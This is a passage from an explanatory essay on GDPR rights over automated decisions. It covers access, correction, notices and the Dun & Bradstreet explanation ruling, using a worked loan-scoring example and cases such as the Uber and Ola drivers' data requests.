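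An inference may be the most consequential item in a person's file and the hardest for that person to guess. Österreichische Post, for example, used an algorithm to estimate Austrians' political leanings from social and demographic data. One man learned that the algorithm had rated him as having a strong affinity for a party he did not support, and he sued for damages.

The right to data portability, which lets people take their data to another service, is narrower than the right of access because it covers only data the person has "provided". Regulators interpret this to include observed data but not inferences, so a driver could take their trip history to a competing platform but not their fraud score. They could still ask to see the score under Article 15.

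There is some uncertainty about what counts as personal data. In *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014), the Court held that the facts about an applicant for a residence permit were personal data, but the legal analysis in the official's file was not. Wachter and Mittelstadt argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that the case law gives people too little control over what organisations infer about them. They propose that controllers be required to justify high-risk inferences in advance. *Nowak* makes it difficult to argue that a score about a named person falls outside the right of access, but Wachter and Mittelstadt's concern about control remains, because seeing a score does not give anyone the power to change it.

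A copy of the data will not contain the lender's formula either, because the rule deducting 45 points per missed payment applies to everyone and is not data about the applicant, as the missed payment and the score of 503 are. The applicant can learn about that rule only through the item on automated decisions, if that item covers the decision.

### From access to correction

The lender's copy may say no more than "missed payments: 1", with the agency's name as its source. The applicant must then send the agency a second request to obtain the full entry. It shows an unpaid bill from two years ago, when somebody else lived at the address. The applicant can send the agency their tenancy agreement and rely on four more articles of the GDPR:

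- **Article 16** requires the agency to correct inaccurate data without undue delay.
- **Article 17** requires it to erase data in certain cases, for instance if it has no lawful reason to hold it.
- **Article 18** lets the applicant have the entry restricted while the agency checks it. The agency may keep the entry but generally may not use it.
- **Article 19** requires the agency to tell everyone who received the entry about the change, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

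Here, correction means removing the entry from the applicant's file, because the bill may be genuine but belongs in someone else's file. Without the entry, the score rises to 548 and the applicant passes.

None of these articles requires the lender to reconsider its refusal. The applicant still has to contest the decision or ask for human intervention, this time with evidence that a loan officer can check. Two access requests and one correction, made one after another, may take three months within the normal time limits, or nine if each organisation uses its full extension. By then, the applicant may have lost the home or car they wanted the loan for.

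An inference is harder to correct than a fact. In *Nowak*, the Court explained that a candidate cannot use the right of correction to change wrong exam answers, because the script accurately records what they wrote. A lender could similarly argue that 503 accurately records what its formula produced. In its guidelines, the Working Party applies the right of correction to scores as well as to the data behind them, but acknowledges the problem. In its example, a medical practice's software places a patient in a group with a high risk of heart disease. The label is not necessarily wrong even if the patient never develops the disease, since it describes only a probability. The patient can, however, add a supplementary statement, perhaps with the results of a more detailed examination.

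For this reason, the applicant should usually dispute the inputs. This will not restore the 60 points deducted for moving house, because they did move. If they think the deduction is unfair, they need to challenge the decision rather than the data.

### What the Uber and Ola drivers obtained

Most people who ask for their data want a handful of records, but drivers for Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, used their right of access to investigate the systems that managed their work. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided both cases on 4 April 2023, the same day it ruled on deactivated accounts.

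The Uber drivers worked in the UK and belonged to the App Drivers and Couriers Union, which was supported by Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data. Their requests included information on "batched matching" (how Uber pairs drivers with passengers), "upfront pricing" and the calculation of average ratings, according to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the case. The Ola drivers asked about their "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and the allocation of journeys, according to WageIndicator's entry on that case, also from April 2023. They also wanted some of their data in a portable form. Most of the two groups' requests concerned inferences, or decisions based on them, rather than data the drivers had supplied themselves.

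The platforms argued that disclosing details of fraud allegations would weaken their security and expose trade secrets, according to Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees*, but the court rejected this argument. That title wrongly suggests a ruling on employment status. *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court's Uber & Ola rulings*, from the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law (IViR), reports that the court recognised the drivers' rights to their personal data and to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, including those on matching, fraud detection and dynamic pricing.

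The drivers had been less successful in the district court in March 2021. According to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*, their organisations complained that the judgment made drivers prove they had been subject to automated decisions before they could demand transparency. This is difficult to prove without the information in dispute. The court did reject Uber's argument that the drivers were abusing their rights, even though it accepted that they might also want evidence about their employment status or for use against Uber.

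Winning in court did not guarantee disclosure. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied with the April decision in the deactivation case, which also required it to give drivers information. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports a penalty of €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day.

These drivers had help from a union, a specialist non-profit and lawyers. A single driver would have struggled even to frame the request. Workers often see too little of a platform's data processing to know what to ask for, according to a news report republished in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands* (2023).

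### How organisations answer requests

In *The Unaccountable State of Surveillance* (2017), Norris, de Hert and colleagues describe how researchers tested the right of access by sending 184 requests to public and private organisations in ten European countries, before the GDPR applied. The researchers did not obtain their data in 43% of cases. Results were worst for the questions most relevant to automated decisions, which 71% of organisations either ignored or failed to answer as the law required.

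For *How do App Vendors Respond to Subject Access Requests?*, Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann (2020) sent requests to the vendors of 225 mobile apps in three rounds between 2015 and 2019. Repeating the requests over this period makes their results more useful for judging the effect of the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. Between 19% and 26% of the vendors were unreachable or did not reply, depending on the round. The vendors fulfilled between 15% and 53% of the requests, and the rate fell between the GDPR's start and the end of the study. Between 7% and 13% of the replies contained deceptive or misleading statements.

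These figures are several years old, and app vendors are not typical of the organisations that make significant decisions. A large credit agency handles requests every day and probably answers a larger share of them. But a person tracing an error from a lender to its source needs a good reply from each. At 53%, the best rate in the app study, they would get both about 28% of the time if the replies were independent.

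People can receive their data and still not learn what they wanted to know. In *Data Subjects' Reactions to Exercising Their Right of Access* (2024), Borem, Pan and colleagues asked 33 people to explore their own data from Amazon, Facebook, Google, Spotify or Uber. The participants wrote down what they hoped to find out, including how the companies collected and used their data. The files often did not contain the answers.

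Such studies probably overstate how complete the replies are. Researchers can check whether a reply includes the email address they gave the company and the purchases they made, but they will not notice if it omits a score they never knew about. The Uber and Ola drivers learned what the platforms were withholding partly because they knew enough from other sources to ask for it by name.

### Other people's data and abusive requests

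Under Article 15(4) of the GDPR, giving someone a copy of their data must not adversely affect the rights of others. Controllers should normally remove or blur the sensitive parts and disclose the rest, because the GDPR's recitals state that protecting others should not lead to a refusal of all information. For example, a driver's trip history shows where passengers live, so the Amsterdam district court let Uber blur the start and end points of trips. Worker Info Exchange worried that this might make it harder for drivers to claim their employment rights.

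The Court of Justice weighed colleagues' interests in a similar way in *Pankki S* (2023). An employee of a Finnish bank who was also a customer wanted to know who had looked at his customer data. The Court held that he could learn when and why staff had consulted it, but could have their names only if he needed them to exercise his rights effectively and if the staff's own rights were taken into account.

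Controllers also risk sending the data to an impostor. Di Martino, Robyns and colleagues (2019), in *Personal Information Leakage by Abusing the GDPR "Right of Access"*, posed as other people when requesting data from 55 organisations, 15 of which disclosed personal information. Controllers therefore have good reason to check identities, although excessive checks can also obstruct legitimate requests.

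A controller may charge a reasonable fee or refuse to act if it can show that a request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". It was unclear whether this could apply to someone's first request until March 2026, when the Court ruled that it can, in a case about the German optician Brillen Rottler. A man living in Austria had subscribed to the company's newsletter and asked for his data less than two weeks later. The company refused, claiming that he systematically signed up for newsletters, requested access and demanded compensation when companies turned him down. Inside Privacy's *EU Court Defines Limits to the GDPR Right of Access* explains that a request can be excessive because of its nature as well as the number of previous requests.

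The exception for abusive requests is narrow. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU*, the controller must prove that the person acted with abusive intent and had no genuine interest in checking whether the processing was lawful. Public reports of serial claims can help to prove this. Few controllers are likely to meet the test in practice, according to datenschutz notizen's *When access requests become abusive*. E+H's *Access, Abuse, Damages* notes that companies that wrongly refuse a request also risk a claim for damages, because the Court confirmed that a breach of the right of access can itself give rise to one.

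A request for data is not abusive merely because the person wants evidence for a dispute. In *FT v DW* (2023), a patient who suspected mistakes in their dental treatment and was considering a claim asked the dentist for a copy of their medical records. The Court held that the dentist had to provide the first copy free of charge, even though the patient's purpose had nothing to do with data protection. The patient already had a real grievance, whereas the newsletter subscriber allegedly made the request to create one.

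### The proposal to restrict access

The Digital Omnibus would go further than the Court. The Commission's amendment to Article 12(5) would let controllers refuse or charge for requests from people who abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data" (quoted in Mondaq's *Digital package on simplification*). A new recital would also lower the standard of proof, so controllers would only have to show to a "reasonable level" that a request was excessive. The recital gives clear examples of bad faith, such as provoking a refusal in order to claim compensation or offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit, but it also treats overly broad requests as excessive.

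German employers had asked for a change of this kind. In its position paper *Making GDPR access rights workable in practice, reducing the burden on undertakings* (2026), BDA, the country's main employers' federation, complains that dismissed employees use requests to put pressure on employers and then offer to drop them in exchange for more severance pay. Large requests can also take a long time to answer. Someone who exchanged 40 emails a day, 220 working days a year, would accumulate 88,000 in ten years. At ten seconds each, checking them for other people's data would take the employer about 244 hours, or six working weeks.

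The federation gives no figures on how common such tactics are. Its argument is much weaker for automated decisions, where the relevant data is usually a short record of inputs and a result that the controller's software can export. The federation would exclude emails that employees wrote or received, which might remove much of the cost without hiding any scores. But it also wants people to justify their requests and show how they serve the protection of their data, and the loan applicant could not explain what was wrong with their file before seeing it.

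EDRi objects that controllers could refuse, delay or charge for requests by claiming abuse or by presuming what the person already knows. In an earlier version of its paper, EDRi (2026) called access a central tool for uncovering unlawful processing and discrimination. In their joint opinion of February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities welcomed a clearer definition of abuse but wanted to link it to abusive intention, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

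This would be a better test than the Commission's, because people often have several purposes at once. An employee who asks how software rated their performance may want both to check the rating and to use it in a dismissal case. *FT v DW* protects that employee today. Under the Commission's wording, the employer could cite the dismissal case as evidence of an improper purpose, but would still have to argue that the employee was abusing the right.

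*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec examined this risk in the European Trade Union Institute study. They applied the proposal to four past workplace cases that had led to enforcement or successful claims, including the Uber and Ola cases. They conclude that the drivers might have found it harder to get the same result, because the platforms could have argued that the drivers were collecting evidence for an employment dispute. Workers might have to make more specific requests, challenge refusals or pay for legal help to get information that their employer already has.

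The study is a legal thought experiment by an institute that represents workers' interests, so it cannot show how courts would rule. The Uber drivers wanted to understand how software made decisions about them, which is close to the core purpose of data protection, and a court might well have sided with them even under the new wording. Delay is the more likely harm. The drivers began their case in 2020 and won on appeal in 2023. Few individual workers could wait that long, and a new ground for refusal would give platforms another point to litigate.

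The member states have kept the idea of making refusals easier. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Council's October 2026 mandate would let companies reject unfounded or excessive requests more easily, but that the Council's press release does not explain how far this goes. An earlier draft from June, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would also have changed what counts as excessive for requests and complaints to data protection authorities. Repetition alone would not have made them excessive, but it could have indicated abusive intent. If that change survives, the regulator could also turn away someone who complains repeatedly about refused requests.

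Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Worker data rights under the GDPR and beyond*, a report on several EU countries, recommends strengthening collective enforcement instead. Article 80 of the GDPR already lets people authorise a non-profit body to complain or sue for them, but each member state decides whether such bodies may act without being asked. The report calls for the article to be fully implemented and mandatory in every member state, which would make it easier for unions to do for other workers what Worker Info Exchange did for the drivers.

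## What must people be told before a decision?

The right of access helps only people who make a request. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require controllers to tell people about automated decisions without being asked, usually before making any. An explanation given before a decision, covering how the system works and what its consequences may be, is called an *ex-ante explanation*, and one given afterwards is called an *ex-post explanation*.

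### The general and the specific

*Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) classifies explanations by subject as well as timing. An explanation may concern "system functionality", meaning a system's general logic, criteria and likely consequences, or it may give the reasons and circumstances behind a specific decision about one person. A controller can describe its system at any time but can give the reasons for a specific decision only after making it.

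| | How the system works | Why it refused this applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | The score depends on income, missed payments and recent moves, and 540 is the pass mark | No explanation is possible yet |
| After the decision | The same description | The score was 503, after deductions of 45 points for a missed payment and 60 for a move |

Wachter and colleagues allow one exception. If a model is simple and the controller discloses all of it, people can work out in advance how it would treat them. The lender's formula is such a model.

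### The 2017 debate on a right to explanation

A year earlier, the researchers Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman had written that the GDPR would create a "right to explanation", which would let people ask why an algorithm had reached a decision about them. Newspapers and parliamentary committees repeated the claim. Wachter and colleagues replied that the GDPR guarantees only a "right to be informed" about how a system works in general.

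Wachter and colleagues pointed out that the minimum safeguards in Article 22(3) of the GDPR do not include an explanation. A right to an explanation of "the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71, which is not binding. In 2013 the European Parliament proposed putting that right in the article itself, but the final text left it in the recital, which suggests that the omission was deliberate. Articles 13 and 14 do not provide such a right either, because they apply when the controller collects the data, before there is a decision to explain. People can request information under Article 15 after a decision, but it uses the same wording as Articles 13 and 14, including the phrase "envisaged consequences", which Wachter and colleagues read as referring to the future.

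Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, objected that this argument disproved only a narrow version of the right. They started from the duty to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". The old directive had required only "knowledge of the logic involved", so "meaningful" must add something. In their view, information is meaningful if a person without technical training can use it, for example to contest a decision or judge whether they have a discrimination claim. A bare list of a model's variables would rarely be enough.

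Selbst and Powles also rejected the distinction between general and specific explanations. Most models give the same output for the same inputs, so anyone who can explain the whole system can explain a particular result once they know the inputs. They thought the drafting history proved little, since the negotiators may have failed to agree or believed that other articles already covered explanation.

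The loan case partly supports both sides. As Selbst and Powles argue, the applicant could use the full formula to calculate their score before applying. But the applicant has not seen their file and does not know it includes the previous tenant's missed payment, so they would get 548 and expect to pass, when their actual score is 503. Selbst and Powles reply that people can obtain their data under Article 15, but someone who expects to be approved has little reason to ask for it.

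If a model combines thousands of variables, people could not do the calculation themselves even with a correct file. Selbst and Powles accept that some systems may be impossible to explain meaningfully, but argue that controllers cannot lawfully use such systems for these decisions without changing them.

*Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* (Moerel and Storm, 2018) describes a range of academic views between these two positions. The EU's Court of Justice settled much of the dispute in its Dun & Bradstreet judgment of February 2025, which *Explaining credit scores* (Langenbucher and Bauer, 2025) discusses.

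### What Articles 13 and 14 require

A controller that makes significant decisions by software alone must tell people that it does so. Under the GDPR, it must also give them meaningful information about the logic involved, and about the significance and likely consequences for them.

The deadline for giving people this information depends on where their data comes from. If the person supplies the data, Article 13 requires the controller to give the information at that moment, so the lender has to include it with the application form. If the data comes from someone else, Article 14 gives the controller a reasonable period of up to one month. The controller must give the information earlier if it contacts the person or passes on the data before then.

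Automated decisions can take seconds, so an organisation that scores people entirely on data from others could reach a decision before the month it has to notify them is up. Article 14 also has wider exceptions than Article 13. For example, a controller need not inform people individually if this would take disproportionate effort, or if a law expressly provides for the controller to obtain the data and protects people's interests. Public bodies that share records to look for fraud may be able to rely on the second exception.

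If a loan officer is meaningfully involved in a decision, the lender does not have to explain the logic of the score, though it must still tell applicants why it uses their data. Lazcoz and de Hert add that people have no right to information about the humans whose involvement takes a decision outside the prohibition. An applicant who is not told about automated decisions therefore cannot tell whether a person will meaningfully consider the case or the lender wrongly believes that one will.

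In draft guidelines from 2017, quoted by Selbst and Powles, the EU's data protection authorities expected controllers in most cases to describe the data they use and its source, how they build a profile, why the profile is relevant and how it feeds into the decision. The authorities considered complex mathematics usually less helpful, but said controllers should supply it if experts need it to check the system. In one example from the guidelines, summarised in Allen & Overy's *WP29 draft guidelines on profiling and automated decision making under the GDPR*, a lender explains that credit scoring helps it lend fairly and responsibly, but that statement alone would do more to promote the lender than to explain its decision.

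According to the ICO's *What rights do people have?* (2026), UK controllers must provide information when they collect data, when someone asks for access, and when they make an automated decision. In the ICO's example, an online shop that offers credit puts a short summary in its sign-up information, links to more detail, and displays brief messages when it is about to use a particular purchase to calculate credit terms. Such notices do not replace the information required later. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* quotes the draft guidance as requiring "decision-specific information about the actual outcome".

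The Digital Omnibus would narrow the duty to inform. AK Europa (2026) warns that people who receive less information will find it harder to exercise their other rights. The Commission's new exception would cover controllers that have a simple relationship with the person and make little use of data, but not those that make solely automated decisions. A firm that wrongly believes its staff are meaningfully involved in decisions might still rely on it. Outside the GDPR, California, Australia and the EU's directive on platform work have their own notice rules.

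### Two notices for the same loan

The lender could put this invented notice on its application form:

> We may use automated tools, including profiling, to help us assess your application. We handle your data fairly and securely. Our privacy policy has more information, including your rights.

Or it could write this one:

> Software alone decides whether to approve your loan. It looks at your income, your missed payments and whether you moved home in the past year. A higher income raises your score. A missed payment lowers it, and a recent move lowers it more. For example, someone earning €36,000 would pass with one missed payment or with a recent move, but not with both. We get the record of missed payments from a credit agency, and these records are sometimes wrong. You can ask the agency for your file, free of charge, before you apply. If we refuse your application, we will tell you why.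 You can then send us more evidence and ask a loan officer to reconsider. The officer can approve the loan.

The words "may" and "help" in the first notice leave open whether a person or a program decides. The notice gives the applicant no option except to apply and wait.

The second notice gives the applicant several choices. They know they moved recently, so they can see that a single missed payment would lead to a refusal, which is a good reason to check the file before applying. One access request and one correction should take about two months, instead of the three they might need after a refusal.

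They could also wait until a year after the move, when the score would be 563, enough to pass even with the wrong entry still on file. If they need the money sooner, they could look for a lender that does not penalise people for moving. If they apply now, they can have their tenancy agreement and new employment contract ready for the loan officer. The GDPR does not entitle them to see that officer before the software decides, although the lender could offer this.

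Even the second notice cannot reveal the mistake. An applicant who is sure they have always paid on time may read it, feel reassured and apply without checking. No general notice can prevent this, because the lender writes one text for everybody and does not know whose file is wrong.

### Do people read and understand notices?

Most people do not read privacy notices closely. In a 2019 Eurobarometer survey, 13% of internet users said they read privacy statements in full. *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2018) tested actual behaviour by asking 543 American students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that would take about half an hour to read. 98% also missed clauses in the separate terms of service that allowed the network to share their data with employers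 and take their first-born child as payment.

The format of a notice makes some difference. Patrick Gage Kelley and colleagues (2010) had 764 people look for information in privacy policies, and found that they were faster and more accurate with standardised tables than with ordinary text. But none of these studies tested notices about automated decisions, and people have more to gain from reading about a loan than about a social network. A notice of four short paragraphs on the application form would probably work better than Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's policy, but there is little direct evidence for this.

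People are also unlikely to read a notice that they are not shown. The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards*, a report on more than 30 employers, describes a firm that used games to assess applicants and decided automatically whom to interview. Its privacy notice disclosed the automated decisions and linked to a form for contesting them, but nothing in the recruitment process pointed applicants to the notice. Another employer's policy said that screening "may be automated", much like the first of the two loan notices. Some employers sent candidates to the software supplier's privacy policy instead of their own.

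The ICO found little evidence that employers explained the logic of their tools or the likely consequences, and none seemed to disclose how accurate the tools were. Employers almost always said that rejected candidates rarely queried a decision. The ICO could not explain why, though candidates may have accepted the results or may not have known there was an automated decision to query. Indifference is a less likely explanation, because job seekers in separate ICO research on public attitudes said they wanted to know when employers used automation, what data it used and how it reached decisions.

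Some of the trade bodies the ICO consulted doubted that even "meaningful" information would help candidates much, because they thought the public does not understand automated decisions. The second loan notice suggests that people's understanding depends on what the controller tries to explain. Few applicants could follow the statistics behind a credit model, but most can understand that moving house and missing a payment together lead to a refusal.

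Edwards and Veale (2018) raise a more serious objection in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, warning of a "transparency fallacy" in which information gives people the illusion of a remedy. The loan applicant could fully understand the second notice and still spend two months correcting a mistake someone else made.

### Would openness help people cheat?

Employers also told the ICO that candidates might use detailed information to "game the system". The ICO accepts that employers need not disclose material that would allow this, but it expects them to explain how they use a tool to make decisions, how accurate it is and what safeguards exist.

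The risk of gaming depends on what people can change. Applicants who learn that missed payments count may start paying bills on time, which is what the lender wants. If they learn that moving house counts, they may leave their new address off the form, but the lender can check the form against the credit agency's records. If the lender instead scored the wording of a personal statement, applicants could copy phrases that scored well without becoming any more likely to repay. Such a score would also be a poor basis for refusing people who didn't know which phrases to use.

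The case for secrecy is strongest in fraud detection. If a bank announced that it examines every transfer above €5,000, criminals would send €4,900. The bank could still disclose that it monitors the size and pattern of transfers, that software may block an account, and how a customer can reach a person who can unblock it. A customer with an honest explanation needs that contact information most, and disclosing it does not help criminals avoid detection.

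General information can also be useful to people who never apply for a loan. A tenants' association that read the second notice might see that the deduction for moving affects renters more than homeowners. It could challenge the rule without waiting for a refused applicant to come forward, and a change would help everyone the rule affects. It matters little here if most applicants skip the notice, as long as the information is public and specific enough for an organisation to use.

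### France's rules for public algorithms

France has gone furthest in making the rules public, though only for decisions by public bodies. Under its Digital Republic Act of 2016, an administrative decision based on an algorithm must include an explicit notice saying so. The person can ask for the rules behind the algorithm and the main features of how the authority applied them. A 2017 decree requires the reply to cover how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, the parameters and any weights as applied to that person, and the operations it carried out.

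These duties also cover decisions in which an official took part, so an authority cannot avoid them by having an official sign the decision. People receive the individual notice with the decision, but public bodies with at least 50 staff must also publish online the rules of the main algorithms on which they base individual decisions. Claimants, journalists and campaign groups can therefore read the rules before a decision is made.

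In 2018 France's Constitutional Council upheld a law that allowed authorities to base more decisions solely on algorithms, but stressed several limits (decision 2018-765 DC). The authority must be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the system treated their case. It may not rely solely on an algorithm if disclosing how the algorithm works would reveal a legally protected secret, or if the algorithm can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

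Under this last limit, an authority could still use machine learning by training a model on past cases, examining it, approving that version and using it unchanged. It could not let the model adjust its own weights after each new claim, because the published rules would soon be out of date and officials might be unable to explain the latest refusal. The Council's approach is close to that of Selbst and Powles, who would also rather abandon a system than go without an explanation.

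The French rules have not ended disputes over disclosure. In 2023 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the source code for older versions of the software that the family benefits agency used to select claimants for checks. The agency withheld the current version, arguing that releasing it would help fraudsters. The group found that low income and unemployment were among the factors that raised a claimant's risk score. In 2024 it and 14 other organisations challenged the system before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Few individual claimants could have analysed and challenged the system using only a notice in a letter or their own file.

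### Registers and impact assessments

A public algorithm register gathers such information in one place. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched theirs in 2020, and the Netherlands has had a national register since 2022. A typical entry describes what a system is for, which data it uses, how people oversee it and whom to contact. Anyone can read the entries, but the authorities choose what to submit. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen argued in *Dutch Comfort* (2021) that registers covering a limited number of systems can encourage "ethics theater".

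Compulsory registers can have gaps too. The UK made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard mandatory for central government departments in February 2024. That November, *The Guardian* reported that no Whitehall department had registered a system since the standard became mandatory, although departments published more records soon afterwards.

These registers cover public bodies, so they would not help the loan applicant. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness. Most of it will be open to the public, but only the authorities will be able to see entries on policing, migration and border control. Companies that supply high-risk credit-scoring systems must register them, but private lenders that use them do not have to, so the applicant might find the product in the database without learning that their own lender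 uses it.

A data protection impact assessment usually contains much more than a notice or a register entry. Article 35 of the GDPR requires the controller to describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to people and the measures against them. The controller must do this before processing starts, while the design is still easy to change. Lazcoz and de Hert propose that controllers use the assessment to plan human intervention before introducing it, and to keep checking whether it works.

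But few people outside the organisation can read the assessment. The GDPR does not require controllers to publish their assessments, and the regulator sees one only if it asks or if the controller consults it because a high risk remains. Controllers must seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate", which leaves them a lot of discretion. Freedom of information laws may give journalists and campaigners access to a public authority's assessment, often with parts blacked out, but these laws generally do not apply to private lenders. A tenants' association that wanted to know whether a lender had considered how its 60-point deduction would affect renters would depend on the lender choosing to publish a summary.

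## What explanation is owed during and after a decision?

The loan applicant needs information about their own case, preferably while the outcome can still change, because a general notice cannot reveal that their file contains someone else's missed payment.

### Information while the outcome is still open

Administrative law, which governs public bodies, has long required something similar. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure against them, and the Court of Justice holds national authorities to the same principle when they apply EU law. In the English case *R v Home Secretary, ex parte Doody* (1993), the House of Lords reasoned that people can rarely make a useful case without knowing what counts against them, so fairness will often require an authority to tell them the gist. A benefits office that plans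 to stop someone's payments over undeclared earnings should therefore say which earnings it means and allow time for a reply.

Automation can weaken the right to be heard. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority skip the hearing if it issues decisions with automatic equipment. The authority must still consider relevant facts that the person has supplied and the automated process would miss. But people who have not seen what data the system holds on them may not know which facts to supply. A chance to reply also gives little protection if the authority treats silence as an admission, as happened in the Robodebt scheme.

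In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires private employers to notify job applicants before rejecting them at least partly because of a purchased background report. This *pre-adverse action notice* must include a copy of the report and a summary of the applicant's rights. If the report lists someone else's conviction, the applicant can tell the employer and dispute the entry with the agency that supplied it.

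The notice can be useful even when the report is accurate. In *Long v SEPTA* (2018), Philadelphia's transport authority had rejected three men for jobs because of drug convictions, without sending them their reports. The men did not deny the convictions, but a federal appeals court let them sue over the missing reports because the FCRA also gives applicants a chance to respond to accurate information. An applicant might point out, for instance, that a conviction is 20 years old.

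The FCRA sets no minimum time that an employer must wait before rejecting the applicant. Federal Trade Commission staff suggested in 1997 that five business days would be reasonable, but a consumer reporting agency normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute, and the employer need not keep the job open. The duty to send a pre-adverse action notice depends on the employer using a report from such an agency, so it generally does not cover software that an employer runs on applicants' CVs itself. Lenders do not have to send this notice.

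The GDPR has no equivalent rule for this stage. The notice under Articles 13 and 14 is too general, and information under Article 15 must be requested. Article 22(3) lets people express their point of view but sets no time for doing so. The Court of Justice has described this as a right to comment on "that decision", which suggests that the decision comes first. The UK's Article 22C is clearer because its safeguards concern decisions already taken. In both systems, a lender may refuse an application before hearing the applicant's views.

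A lender could add the missing stage voluntarily. Before refusing the loan, its software could tell the applicant that a credit agency has reported a missed payment, that the application will fail because of it, and that they have 14 days to reply. The applicant would send their tenancy agreement, a loan officer would disregard the entry, and the score would rise to 548 before any refusal.

Only people facing a refusal would need such a message, which limits the cost. The argument for waiting before acting is weaker in fraud cases, because a bank that warned a suspect before freezing an account might lose the money. The bank could still hear from the customer promptly after the freeze.

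### The €10 phone contract

The leading judgment on explanations after a decision is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025. It interprets Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant, solely automated decisions about them.

A mobile phone operator refused to sign or renew a €10-a-month contract with a customer known as CK after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her insufficiently creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency appealed, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her.

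In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency. The agency had given CK a score and said it had applied "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data, but she could not tell from this how it had reached the score.

The ruling became final, yet CK still received no explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had disclosed nothing new. CK took the city to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to tell her. This included her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the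 information she was given.

The information CK received showed very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month, so there was good reason to want a check. In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much a controller must explain and whether the person must be able to verify the explanation. It also asked what should happen if the explanation contained trade secrets or other people's data.

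### What the Court required

The Court held that a controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to obtain the specific result. It called this a "genuine right to an explanation". The right covers both how the system works and the decision it produced, so the Court rejected the narrow reading from the 2017 debate. It reasoned mainly that people cannot properly contest a decision, or give their view on it, without understanding why the controller made it.

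Because of the word "actually", the agency in CK's case had to explain any difference between the assessment the operator relied on and the one described to her.

The person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", a phrase that is not in the corresponding passage of the English judgment. The addition probably makes no practical difference, because a controller could hardly explain the procedure it applied to someone's data without saying how it used the data.

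According to the Court, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. Suppose a model adds up 300 weighted variables. A list of the weights or a log of all 300 multiplications would contain everything needed to calculate the score, but few applicants could tell from either which entries had counted against them. The controller has to identify what mattered, however complex the model is. The lender's formula has only three inputs, so showing it with the applicant's figures filled in might well be enough.

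The Court also suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. This is a *counterfactual explanation*, which states what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. For example, the lender could say that the applicant would have scored 548 without the missed payment. The Court left the Vienna court to decide whether this would be enough for CK, and did not specify which changes a controller should describe. The lender could also truthfully say that the applicant would have passed with an income of €48,400, but that would be much less helpful because it would not draw attention to the mistake.

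The Court ruled that people should check the accuracy of their own data through the general right of access. It did not adopt the expert's list or entitle CK to see other customers' scores. A person may therefore receive a clear explanation without being able to test whether it is true. If they doubt it, they have to rely on a regulator or court to examine the system.

### Weighing trade secrets

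Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A controller that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must submit the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person seeking the explanation may see.

An Austrian law generally denied people a right of access where access would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a provision. The interests have to be weighed in each case, so a member state may not fix the result in advance.

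In the loan case, four applicants could reconstruct the lender's entire formula by comparing their data and scores, if they knew that it simply added and subtracted points. An applicant earning €30,000 with no missed payments or recent move scores 590, and a similar applicant earning €40,000 scores 620. Each extra €1,000 is therefore worth three points, and the starting score is 500. The score of a third applicant with one missed payment would reveal the 45-point deduction for it, and the score of a fourth who had just moved would reveal the 60-point deduction for moving.

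The lender may have a legitimate interest in keeping competitors from doing this. But to discover the error, the refused applicant only needs to know that a missed payment was on file and that they would have got the loan without it. A court could order the lender to disclose those two facts and let it withhold the exact weights. More complex models are harder to reconstruct from individual explanations, so the case for secrecy may be weaker for them.

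The procedure helps only once a dispute has reached a regulator or court, so a controller can still gain time by making an unjustified claim of secrecy. Most people would give up long before CK did. Her dispute concerned a contract worth €120 a year, and more than five years passed between the ruling in her favour and the judgment of the Court of Justice.

### After the judgment

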